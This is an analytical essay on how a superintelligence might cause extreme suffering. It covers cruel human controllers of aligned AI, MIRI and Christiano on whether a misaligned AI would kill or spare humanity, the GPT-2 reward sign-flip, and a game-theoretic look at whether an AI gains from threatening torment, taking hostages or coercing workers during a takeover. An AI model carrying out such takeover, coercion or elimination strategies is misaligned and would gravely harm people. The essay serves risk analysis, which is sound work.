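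Because deliberate killing reveals what people want for its own sake, they left out deaths that nobody intended, such as the roughly 30 million in the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward and a similar number in famines in British India. As technology improves, they argue, fewer people will die of hunger, disease or incompetence, and the world will increasingly reflect the wishes of the powerful. The preferences behind past atrocities would then be a better guide to the future than the total number of deaths.

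One reader objected that the Mongols, who tolerated other religions, committed vast atrocities because they wanted an empire and had an unusually effective way of fighting. In this view, ideology often accompanies a conquest that would have happened anyway, and the danger comes from a large imbalance of power. One author replied that the United States had an enormous military advantage between about 1990 and 2015 without comparable bloodshed, and that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anybody suffer forever. The second point matters more here, because a superintelligent Genghis Khan might kill millions of rivals but would probably stop hurting the survivors once they submitted.

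The label "fanatical" can also become too broad. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement from the United States. One could call the purge fanatical, since its supporters saw communism as an absolute evil. But if the word covers any ideology whose followers commit a massacre, it is much less surprising that fanatics commit most massacres.

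A larger problem is that the data count deaths. The Nazis built extermination camps to be rid of the Jews, and most of the other regimes on the list also wanted their enemies gone. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people during the Great Purge, but they did it to get confessions and then shot the prisoners. If these regimes had controlled a superintelligence, their rivals might have died sooner and in greater numbers without suffering longer. Althaus and colleagues reply that the cruelty in places such as the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison seems to have gone beyond anything needed to extract information or frighten the public. This is probably right, and it suggests that some guards and leaders wanted to inflict pain. Even so, the atrocity data are much stronger evidence that fanatics kill on a huge scale than that they would choose to keep their victims alive to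 suffer.

### Whether cruelty on this scale would find support

Critics say the argument from human hatred confuses very different things. Most societies have had an underclass, and most people can think of someone they would like to see punished, but neither fact shows that people would approve of the worst torture imaginable. Ordinary people have taken part in atrocities, though usually under heavy social pressure and after years of propaganda, and relatively few of them tried to maximise the pain.

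Many people also oppose torture. Over the past few centuries, governments have outlawed forms of cruelty towards prisoners, children, the mentally ill and animals that earlier generations accepted. People also have a selfish reason to support such laws, because they do not want to become victims themselves. Better monitoring could make the laws easier to enforce. But this trend depends on who is in charge. North Korea still runs political prison camps where torture is standard practice, despite public revulsion elsewhere.

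Another reply is that people might give up cruel wishes if they thought carefully about them. Designers could build an AI to follow what its controllers would want after such thought instead of what they want now, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. A controller who learned how his enemies came to their beliefs and understood exactly what they were suffering might no longer want to punish them.

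Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would work on fanatics. They imagine a theocratic ruler who obtains a superintelligence in 2040, after decades of torturing and executing people. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless crimes. He may want above all to have his faith vindicated, and he may want to become more zealous rather than more open-minded. *Absolute Certainty and Political Ideology* (Costello and Bowes, 2022) gives some reason to take this doubt seriously. Across six online samples totalling 2,889 participants, about one in three ideological extremists said they were 100 per cent certain of their political beliefs, compared with about one in fifteen other people. However, people who are certain today might not remain so after learning a great deal more.

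Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists clever enough to build an aligned superintelligence would also have the humility to aim it at something better than their own commandments. But they could steal one instead of building it. The Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons without becoming any more tolerant, partly by using designs from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

Reflection might therefore soften many controllers, perhaps most, but it isn't guaranteed to soften the worst ones. It also helps only if somebody builds the AI to reflect on its controllers' behalf. An AI that simply follows present instructions would carry out a cruel order immediately.

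### Whether to oppose alignment

The case for opposing alignment on these grounds depends on how the likely results of success compare with those of failure. Suppose that an aligned AI comes under the control of cruel people with probability *p* and produces a future of value −*B*, and that otherwise it produces a good future of value *G*. If extinction has a value of zero, alignment is worse than extinction when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. With *p* at 1 per cent, the cruel future must be more than 99 times as bad as the good future is good for alignment to be worse. Defenders of the argument seem to believe that *p* is close to 1, because they expect almost any human group to want to torment somebody. The survey does not support a probability anywhere near that high, even if one takes every answer at face value.

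People who give happiness no weight set *G* at zero, and then even a very small *p* makes alignment look worse than extinction, assuming that an unaligned AI would kill everyone and cause no suffering itself. If an unaligned AI has a probability *q* of producing an equally terrible future, opposing alignment reduces the expected suffering only when *q* is smaller than *p*. But *q* could be substantial, because unaligned AIs might threaten one another's populations or run huge numbers of suffering minds for their own purposes. Another possibility is a near miss, in which AIs are only half aligned. Obstructing alignment research could make this more likely, since companies want products that do what customers ask and will go on trying to align their systems whatever the critics do.

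Many people whose main concern is extreme suffering reject the conclusion for practical reasons too. If they became known for trying to bring about human extinction, they would lose the goodwill of nearly everyone else. If somebody then built an aligned AI anyway, its controllers would be less willing to listen to them about banning torture. Some also hope that a surviving humanity could reduce suffering elsewhere by bargaining with other civilisations, though this is speculative.

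Althaus and colleagues think alignment is beneficial overall, partly because most humans are fairly benevolent and an AI that takes after them would probably be too. They would rather change who controls the technology and what it will agree to do than oppose alignment. People who fear both cruel controllers and uncontrolled machines could also support delaying superintelligence until there are better protections against both, an option that the argument for opposing alignment largely omits.

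### What stands between a cruel controller and the act

In the past, a tyrant needed many people to carry out his orders. Guards could refuse, officials could leak documents, and officers could turn on him. The possibility of such resistance gave victims some protection, but it has always been unreliable. Althaus and colleagues observe that internal protest did not overthrow the most fanatical totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A superintelligence could weaken this protection further by replacing the guards and officials and watching everyone who was left. It would also put more distance between the controller and his victims, which could make it easier for him to harm them. The crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand.

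Other powers might intervene if they knew what was happening and were able to act. But North Korea has survived with an economy of about $30 billion because it can inflict enormous damage on anyone who attacks it. Althaus and colleagues expect that future weapons, or the distances involved in settling space, could favour defenders even more. Foreign governments may also decide that the victims are not worth a war, particularly if the victims are digital minds and the public doubts that they can suffer. Having several powers would still limit how many people one cruel controller could reach, though it would not help those already under his control.

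The law deters people who expect to answer to a court. International treaties ban torture, but they are poorly enforced, and a controller with a decisive military advantage could ignore them. The law matters more before he gains that advantage, because it gives employees, soldiers and judges a clear reason to refuse an order to torture. It also lets them coordinate, since each knows that the others recognise the same rule.

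An AI could refuse cruel orders. Developers already train their models to decline some requests, and they can write principles that take priority over instructions from executives and officials. Anthropic instructs its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If such training worked on a superintelligence, a cruel controller could not rely on it to carry out his plan.

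However, whoever controls the training also controls the principles. A government that took over a developer could order its engineers to train the refusals away, and a thief with a copy of the model could try the same. Refusal also carries a risk, because an AI that overrides its controllers when it thinks they are wrong is harder to correct if its own judgement is faulty. A narrow list of things it must never do, such as torturing people or helping with a coup, reduces this risk because it leaves the controllers in charge of nearly everything else.

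### Proposed safeguards

Most proposals are meant to keep superintelligence away from cruel people. One is to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training a model, which anyone with enough computers can use to run it. Althaus and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation RAND as evidence that AI companies are not ready for attacks by the most capable states. They also favour controls on advanced chips, which they compare to the uranium controls that helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. They acknowledge that export controls may raise tensions with China and encourage it to develop its own chip industry.

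Security of this kind protects a model against outsiders, but not against a cruel person inside the company or government that owns it. It may strengthen that person's position by preventing anyone else from having a comparable model. One reader of the essay argued that even if the United States won the race, it would not remain a liberal democracy by default, because the winning company's chief executive or board would decide what its AIs did.

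Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, address this problem in their work on AI-assisted coups. They worry about models with secret loyalties to particular people and about small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, publishing the rules that models follow, giving more people access to advanced capabilities, and training models to refuse to help with coups. Wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse the technology, so it makes most sense for shared use under supervision, where several institutions can see what the AI is doing but none can copy it.

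Another approach is to screen people for malevolent traits. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann proposed developing tests that candidates could not easily cheat, so that institutions could keep malevolent people out of powerful positions. Althaus and his later co-authors are much less hopeful about doing this in time. They consider most existing tests of malevolence almost useless because of methodological flaws, and they doubt that governments or AI companies would turn away strong candidates because of the results. They suggest that developers could at least screen the workers who rate a model's answers during training, which would help to shape the AI's character but would not stop a cruel executive.

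If fanatics ended up sharing power with everyone else, the remaining safeguard would be a rule like the one Althaus and colleagues propose, which is that any constitution for a world with superintelligence should forbid deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. A very wide range of political and religious groups could accept this rule, because they would give up very little by doing so. To enforce it, those sharing power would need to be able to inspect one another's computers, and they would have to agree to this before any of them became strong enough to refuse.

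## The view that a superintelligence would remove its rivals, not torment them

An uncontrolled AI whose goals have nothing to do with people would have no wish to keep its enemies alive and in pain, as a ruler who hates them might. Many researchers who expect such a superintelligence to be disastrous therefore think it would kill its rivals or make them powerless, without further cruelty. The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

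### An AI with no interest in people

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. The AI has to get past them, but its goal gives it no reason to care how they feel. MIRI also compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that adapts to everything its opponent does and always plays at full strength. Stockfish takes an opponent's queen only if that helps it win, and it needs no human-like emotions to play this way.

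Yudkowsky (2017) discusses fates worse than death in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI causing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people. He calls a hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target" because the AI would have to want, or at least single out, particular outcomes that are very bad for people.

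An AI that tormented people as an end in itself would need a goal that picks out minds, distinguishes suffering from other mental states and favours more of it. A goal about paperclips or theorems does none of this. Goals that meet all three conditions are probably a small share of all possible goals, but that is weak evidence that an AI won't have one, because nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Developers train their systems on human writing and judgements, to do work for people. Goals that involve people are therefore much more likely than they would be under random selection, although most of them may still have nothing to do with pain.

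Another part of the case is that an AI would not leave resources for humans just because it could easily spare them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To let sunlight reach Earth, it would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault has no reason to hand over the money just because he can easily afford it.

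At 100 watts each, all the human bodies on Earth use about 800 gigawatts, which Yudkowsky notes is only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the planet. An AI with no interest in people would not use even that much power to keep them happy or miserable.

We can use this argument to predict what an indifferent AI would do, but not how likely an AI is to be indifferent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI catastrophe would not require consciousness, hostility or an intention to harm anyone. They are probably right, but an AI could still learn to be vindictive from the people whose writing it was trained on.

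### Why removal would end the rivalry

Even an AI that is indifferent to humans would have a reason to act against potential rivals. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could probably build another, which could threaten the first. The AI could try to watch everyone on Earth closely enough to stop them, while they looked for ways around the surveillance, but Soares thinks it would be much easier to kill them.

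Tormenting rivals would leave the AI with a harder job than watching them. Suppose it terrorises the staff of a competing laboratory into giving up. They still know how to build a superintelligence and now have a stronger motive to do it, so the AI has to guard them and keep its threat believable for as long as they live. If it kills them or destroys their computers, it no longer has to worry about what they decide. It might instead get so far ahead that nothing they built could matter.

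The argument that guards would use up resources is weaker when the AI is very powerful. One reader of Soares's post replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would need few resources compared with the energy that keeps the human alive. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone.

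If these guesses are roughly right, a very powerful AI could kill everyone, spare them or torment them using a negligible share of its resources, so even a faint preference about people could determine which it did. This was Christiano's main criticism of Soares. He thinks an AI with messy preferences might slightly favour or oppose the survival of the civilisation that created it. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at closer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent.

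MIRI's research leaders, by contrast, put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone, though they do not claim to be certain. All of these figures are personal judgements. Christiano and MIRI disagree about whether people would survive, but neither predicts that an AI would normally torture the survivors.

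The elimination argument therefore depends more on the AI's motives than on the resources torment would take. An indifferent AI has no reason to torment people it has already beaten, even if it could do so easily. But it might still cause terrible suffering before it won, or find a use for some of the people it had defeated. And an AI that developers had tried to make humane might not be indifferent.

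### When the AI still needs people

A sufficiently capable AI might kill everyone within hours or days, before most people understood what was happening. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that a weaker superintelligence could cause more suffering. An AI only just strong enough to win would have to fight for longer, with cruder weapons. It might also need people as workers, or as parts of systems it couldn't yet build from scratch.

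The post compares this to factory farming. People confine animals because they cannot yet produce meat and leather as cheaply without them. A much more capable civilisation could make these products without animals. Similarly, an AI with some strange preference about human-like creatures might have to satisfy it with real humans until it could make a substitute. The post calls this stage a "dangerous middle zone", in which an AI can overpower humanity but can't do so cleanly or manage without people.

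Most of the suffering in this comparison is a by-product, as it is on farms. But human workers, unlike hens, can understand an order and refuse it, so an AI that depended on them would have a reason to frighten them. Slave owners flogged people to make them work. Christiano also thinks that weak AI systems might threaten humans during a takeover, and carry out the threats, to make them back down. A long war would endanger everyone, but the AI would mostly coerce people who could help it or stop it, and engineers at a rival laboratory might be able to do both.

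The forced labour would probably not last forever. Once the AI could replace its workers with robots, it would have no reason to coerce them, and perhaps no reason to keep them alive. Several years of forced labour across the planet would be one of the worst events in history, but it would fall far short of an s-risk.

The post concludes that if alignment is going to fail, a later failure is better because the AI will be more capable. This compares only cases in which the AI wins, and a weaker AI is more likely to lose. Suppose a weaker AI wins with probability *a* and causes suffering *A* when it does, while a stronger one wins with probability *b* and causes *B*. If failed attempts cause no suffering, the weaker AI is worse in expectation only when *aA* is greater than *bB*. If the weaker AI wins one time in ten and the stronger one nine times in ten, a win by the weaker AI would have to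 cause more than nine times as much suffering as a win by the stronger one.

A failed takeover could also frighten governments into preventing the next one. The post calls this the strongest objection to its practical advice, but does not estimate how well governments would use the warning. It also concedes that a very capable AI might replace humans with artificial creatures that could suffer. The argument is more convincing as a description of how an indifferent AI could come to use coercion than as a reason to prefer stronger AIs.

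### Rivals kept for exchange or information

Even an AI that no longer needed human workers might find some people worth keeping. Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save the states of human brains and sell them to aliens it met later. That alone would give it no reason to be cruel, since a buyer who cared about people would presumably want them in good condition. It could have a reason if it held people hostage to put pressure on another superintelligence that protected them. It would gain most from holding people its opponent particularly cared about, whether or not those people had ever opposed the AI holding them.

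A captured rival could also be useful as a source of information. The chief engineer of a competing project, for example, knows how its systems work and where they are vulnerable. Human interrogators have often used torture to get secrets, although people in pain will say almost anything to make it stop. An AI that could copy a brain and understand the copy would have much better methods. It could ask the copy a question, restore the saved state and try again with different wording, repeatedly. If digital minds can suffer, a frightened copy might still suffer through thousands of these attempts.

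In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI might run conscious simulations of people to understand human psychology, then discard them when it had nothing more to learn. An AI that wanted to predict or outwit a particular rival would have a reason to simulate that person. It would have little reason to keep running the simulation once the rivalry was over, so a purely practical motive would limit how long the suffering lasted.

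### Near misses

A near miss starts with developers who are trying to give an AI good values. Suppose they write a function *V* that scores every possible future according to human values. A flourishing civilisation gets a high score, a universe containing only paperclips gets zero, and a universe full of people in agony gets the lowest score. The developers then build an AI that tries to bring about the future with the highest score.

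If a programming error reverses the sign, the AI maximises −*V*. Where the flourishing civilisation had a score of +100 and the universe of agony −100, the error swaps their scores. The AI then pursues the worst future as skilfully as it would have pursued the best one. The same error in a paperclip maximiser would only make it minimise the number of paperclips. That could still kill everyone, but the AI's goal would not refer to human misery.

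An AI's values could also be slightly wrong without being reversed. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AIs that care about people in a distorted way. One preserves humanity but edits people to suit its own tastes. Another fulfils all of humanity's apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance. A third copies people into a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first to master it become its permanent dictators. Anyone could suffer under these AIs, but people with enemies would have special reason to fear the second and third.

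Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They also doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from everything it read. If it did, they say, it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards the things people like. Training does push models towards answers people approve of, so some such bias seems likely, though it might not survive in a superintelligence.

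People who hold this view have another reason to doubt that an AI would end up with almost perfect values. They argue that engineers skilled enough to give it every human value except one could almost certainly stop it from acting until they had added the last one. This is a good reply to the worry about a missing value, but a weaker reply to the worry that a goal might be reversed. Skilled engineers still make small mistakes, and a mistake in one line of code can reverse a goal that they otherwise specified correctly.

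The bug that reversed a language model's goal at OpenAI was this kind of mistake. Daniel Ziegler and his colleagues describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2, an early model, to continue text in ways that human raters liked when a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying too far from ordinary text, so the model's writing remained fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only that. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem afterwards.

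The GPT-2 accident shows that a system with a reversed goal can remain competent. But anyone who read a few lines of GPT-2's writing could see the problem, so the accident does not show that a superintelligence is likely to go wrong in the same way. A catastrophe would require an error that testers missed, or one that arose later in a system nobody could stop. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has informally put the probability of an AI maximising the opposite of human values at about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. Nobody can check that figure against past cases, because there is no record of comparable accidents in very powerful systems.

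An AI with reversed values would try to hurt everyone it could, including the people who built it, with no special interest in their rivals. Near misses therefore endanger humanity in general, while an AI that uses coercion or hostages has reasons to choose particular victims.

### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

In a 2017 article, Yudkowsky proposes that developers avoid any AI design that a simple error could cause to produce a fate worse than death. He calls this "separation from hyperexistential risk". A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34, and engineers deal with this by trying to prevent errors. He thinks this may be the best anyone can do about extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is always similar to one that could destroy it. But fates worse than death are a much narrower range of outcomes, so he thinks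 developers could also try to keep their designs far from any that would produce them.

An AI that maximised *V* would violate this principle even if its code never failed, because an extortionist could work out that the most effective threat against it was the future with the lowest value of *V*. The proposal therefore matters for rivalry between AIs as well as for accidents.

One apparent solution is to make the AI maximise *V* + *W*, where *W* treats something harmless as the worst possible event. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, and an extortionist would threaten to do the same. *W* is an example of a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what matters.

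Arbital's article explains why this version would fail. The AI would realise that the only reason anyone had to make the papers was that its own goal treated them as terrible. It could therefore prevent them by removing *W* from its successor's goal, which would also remove the protection. Developers could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway, so that deleting *W* would not prevent it. But they would have to give *W* just enough weight for the AI to spend a little effort preventing the event without neglecting everything else.

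Yudkowsky prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI's goal. An early system could carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects that its operators had not approved, without knowing which were the worst. If people trained it with labelled examples, they could label death and everything worse than death simply as "bad". An AI that then sought bad outcomes by mistake would have no reason to prefer torture to extinction. The accident with GPT-2 shows why this might help. The model learned to produce explicit text because raters had given such text especially low scores, and it would have been less likely to do so if they had scored all unwanted text equally.

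One reader of the article pointed out that an AI that treated all bad outcomes alike would have no preference between human extinction and something much worse. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they want to avoid. To find out how much someone values being free of pain, for example, it would have to compare that with being in pain.

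Language models have made the proposal harder to carry out since 2017. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including detailed descriptions of what people fear. Developers can no longer hope to keep knowledge of fates worse than death out of such a model, so they would have to stop that knowledge from shaping its goals. MIRI argues that developers have no reliable way to give a model particular inner goals or to check which goals it has. If MIRI is right, developers could follow Yudkowsky's advice about labels and still not know whether the model's goals were far enough from the worst outcomes.

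The proposal also raises a question about rules that forbid an AI to inflict extreme suffering, since any such rule has to identify what it forbids. The risk is smaller if the rule just blocks certain actions, because an AI whose rule fails loses a restraint but gains no desire to torture anyone. Making the prevention of suffering the AI's main goal is riskier, because a flipped sign could make the AI try to cause suffering instead.

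## Whether threatening extreme suffering pays

A threat of extreme suffering is useful to an AI only if it changes what rivals do and the AI has no easier way to get the same result. Both conditions are simplest to examine when one strong AI faces much weaker rivals, such as small laboratories trying to build a competing system. The following example uses invented numbers to show which assumptions matter.

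### The rival's calculation

Suppose a rival would gain 10 by building a competing AI, and the strong AI has a 1 per cent chance of catching it. If the rival regards the penalty as a loss of 500, its expected loss is 1 per cent of 500, or 5, which is less than the gain, so it builds the AI. If it regards the penalty as a loss of 5,000, its expected loss is 50, and it gives up. Any penalty it regards as a loss of more than 1,000 is enough to deter it, because the expected loss is then greater than 10.

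This is why the argument for terror extends to fates worse than death. If the head of a laboratory regards his own death as a loss of 500, a 1 per cent risk of execution will not deter him, so the AI would have to threaten something worse. But this result depends on the figures. If he regards his death as a loss of 2,000, the same risk of execution is enough to deter him. If the AI could catch one rival in ten, any penalty above 100 would be enough. Threats of a fate worse than death therefore add most to deterrence when the AI rarely catches anyone and its rivals are willing to risk their lives.

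Economists who study ordinary crime know the trade-off between the severity of a punishment and its likelihood. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any alternative. If *Y* is the gain, *f* the penalty and *p* the chance of conviction, the offender's expected utility is *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *U* is the value the offender puts on each result. Risk-neutral offenders care only about the expected penalty, *pf*, so a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the penalty and deter just as many people while spending less on police and courts. At the extreme, it would catch almost nobody and punish those few as harshly as it could. The case for rare, harsh punishment is even stronger if offenders dislike risk. Becker thought the cost of police and courts helped explain why Britain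 and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a small chance of capture.

The policy fails if offenders enjoy taking risks, because a higher chance of conviction then deters them more than a proportionately higher penalty. Becker also suggested that judges and juries may refuse to convict when penalties are very harsh, but an AI would have no jury to persuade. He counted an offender's suffering as a loss to society, which gives a government a reason not to punish more than it needs to. An AI that cared nothing for its rivals would count only its own expenses.

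Another restraint would remain, because people who face the maximum penalty for a minor offence have nothing more to lose by committing a worse one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that if the law punishes both minor assault and murder with death, it gives an attacker no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Stigler called the effect of the extra penalty for a worse crime "marginal deterrence".

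An AI that punished every form of resistance as severely as possible would have no marginal deterrence, because rivals couldn't reduce their punishment by resisting less. Suppose a laboratory has secretly started building a competitor when it learns that the AI will torment anyone who has ever tried to build one. Its expected loss is 50 whether it stops or finishes, but finishing also gains it 10, so it finishes. It may even work faster, since a powerful AI of its own might protect it. The strong AI could avoid this by promising to spare rivals who stopped and keeping its worst penalties for those who attacked it, but rivals would have to believe the promise as well as the threat.

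Punishing innocent people by mistake also weakens a threat. Stigler observed that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because people then risk punishment whether or not they offend. Suppose the AI in the example also punishes people who have built nothing, with probability *r*. Building then raises a person's risk of punishment only from *r* to 1 per cent. A penalty of 5,000 deters if 5,000 × (0.01 − *r*) is greater than 10, so *r* must be below 0.8 per cent. At 0.9 per cent, building adds an expected loss of only 5 and becomes worthwhile again. A penalty ten times as bad as the rival's own death can therefore fail to deter if the AI is bad at telling its enemies from other people.

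### The AI's calculation

Suppose a rival's success would lower the strong AI's payoff by 20, and punishing the rival would lower it by 1 more. The AI's payoffs are as follows.

| | The AI does not punish | The AI punishes |
|---|---|---|
| The rival does not build | 0 | −1 |
| The rival builds | −20 | −21 |

In both rows the AI does better if it does not punish. Restraint, rather than inflicting harm, is therefore the dominant strategy in this example, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. A rival who understands the table will think the threat is a bluff. These payoffs alone cannot support the claim that coercion is a good strategy for almost any goal. That claim holds only if the AI has committed itself to punishing, or if later rivals will notice what happened to this one.

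Even a credible threat is worth making only if the AI would lose less by it than by the alternatives. The AI could instead remove a rival in advance by buying the company, wrecking its computers or killing its staff. Suppose the AI loses 3 units by removing a rival and 20 units if a rival builds. Suppose also that a share *q* of threatened rivals would build anyway, because they have not heard of the threat, do not believe it or do not care. Punishing them adds almost nothing to the AI's losses, since it catches only one builder in a hundred. If the AI relies on the threat, it loses about 20*q* units per rival on average, so removal is better when *q* is above 15 per cent. If the AI loses only 0.1 units by removing a rival, removal is better when *q* is above 0.5 per cent, and the threat is better only if it deters more than 199 rivals in 200.

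One clear advantage of a threat over removal is that it can reach people the AI has not identified. If the AI cannot tell who is going to build a competitor, it may have to remove everyone who could. If fifty people have the necessary skills for every one who would use them, removing all fifty at a loss of 0.1 each means a total loss of 5. The AI then loses less by making the threat, as long as no more than a quarter of the real rivals ignore it. Removal also means a greater loss when the rivals are useful. If an AI needs a laboratory's engineers to run its power stations and their work is worth 5 to it, it loses 5.1 by killing them instead of 0.1, which again puts the threshold at about a quarter.

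Superior capability would change every number in the example, though not always in the same direction:

- **The chance of catching a rival** would rise. At 50 per cent, a penalty only has to exceed 20 to deter a rival who hopes to gain 10, and losing its equipment might be enough.
- **The cost of punishing** would fall, perhaps to a thousandth. But −20.001 is still worse than −20, so the AI would still need some other reason to punish.
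- **The cost of removal** would fall as well, since a more capable AI would be better at sabotage, bribery and killing.
- **The cost of a rival's success** might fall if the AI were so far ahead that a newcomer could not catch up. If it fell from 20 to 0.67 while removal fell from 3 to 0.1, the threshold would stay at 15 per cent. If it fell below 0.1, the AI would have no reason to remove the rival, and hardly any reason to threaten it.
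- **The share who resist** might fall, because the AI could work out what each person feared most and make its threats more convincing.

Greater capability makes an AI's threats more effective, but it probably helps the AI more in disabling rivals directly. Wrecking a laboratory's computers depends mainly on the AI's own skill, while a threat also depends on what frightened people decide to do. Some will misunderstand the threat, and some will refuse on principle. A more capable AI would also catch more of the people who defy it, which undermines the original reason for extreme penalties, that it would seldom catch anyone.

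### Commitment and reputation

In the example, the AI would lose very little by committing itself to the threat, because it would lose 1 for each rival it punished and would rarely have to punish anyone. It would be harder to convince people who cannot inspect its code that it was committed, but they would not have to be certain. If the penalty is 5,000, a rival gives up when it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the AI is committed, since the expected loss would then be 50, and 20 per cent of that equals the gain of 10. If the penalty is 50,000, a 2 per cent chance is enough. This gives the AI a second reason to threaten something worse, but a worse threat helps only if people's belief in it falls more slowly than the penalty rises.

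An AI without any such commitment could still punish one rival to frighten the next. Punishing lowers the AI's payoff by 1, and each rival who gives up raises it by 20, so the punishment is worthwhile if it makes a single later rival more than 5 percentage points more likely to give up. If a hundred later rivals are watching, an average increase of just over 0.05 percentage points is enough. This is the best objection to the table above, which assumes that the AI meets only one rival.

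In 1978, the German economist Reinhard Selten found a difficulty with this reply, known as the chain-store paradox. A chain has shops in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the competitor opens, the chain can share the market, which earns each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to scare off, so it will share the market, and the last competitor knows this. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot influence the twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all twenty competitors open their shops, even though it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few to scare off the others.

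Selten accepted the logic but said that if he ran the chain, he would fight the early competitors and expect it to work. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, explained why he might be right. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain can profit by fighting early, because each fight makes them think this is more likely. It loses this incentive only when few competitors are left.

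An AI's rivals would probably have doubts of this kind. Nobody can currently verify a model's goals, so rivals could not rule out that it was vindictive, and an AI that was not vindictive could exploit that doubt. The AI also might not know which rival would be the last. Both points weaken the chain-store paradox as an objection to terror, at least until the AI has won completely. But reputation gives the AI a reason to carry out whatever penalty it has threatened, and that penalty need not be torment. For example, the AI could become known for destroying its rivals' computers, which would frighten the others and set back the rival it punished.

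Repeated games can also have outcomes much worse than any player wants. The folk theorem is a family of results about games that continue indefinitely between players who care enough about the future. Roughly, the theorem is that any possible average outcome can be stable if it leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on them. Players keep it stable by punishing anyone who departs from it and anyone who fails to join in the punishment.

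For example, ten guards might all mistreat prisoners even though none of them wants the prisoners to suffer. The effort leaves each guard 1 point worse off a day. But if a guard refuses, the other nine make him lose 5 points the next day, and they do the same to any guard who won't help punish him. Refusing would save a guard 1 point today but lose him 5 tomorrow, so each keeps mistreating prisoners, although all ten would be better off if they stopped together. AI systems that enforced rules on one another could get stuck in the same way, and their victims could be people none of them had any other reason to hurt.

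The folk theorem shows that such arrangements can be stable, but not that they are likely. It equally allows kind arrangements, since the guards could use the same threats to enforce a ban on cruelty. It also applies less easily to one strong AI facing weak rivals than to several agents who cannot get rid of each other. A strong AI that disliked endless rounds of punishment could end them by removing its rivals.

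### Evidence from crime and war

Nobody can measure how many people would defy a superintelligence, but research on crime and counterinsurgency gives some idea of how people respond to severe penalties. It also suggests that threats can turn bystanders into enemies, which the example leaves out. If each threat creates *z* new rivals on average, its cost rises from 20*q* to about 20(*q* + *z*), and removal, at 3, has the lower cost once *q* + *z* exceeds 15 per cent. Removal can make enemies too, particularly if it involves killing people in public.

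#### Certainty and severity

People with experience of the courts have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker reported two 1960s studies, by Arleen Smigel and Isaac Ehrlich, that compared American states using federal figures for seven serious crimes. States had less crime where conviction was more likely and where punishments were heavier, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed later research in 2013 and also found much better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer prison sentences do.

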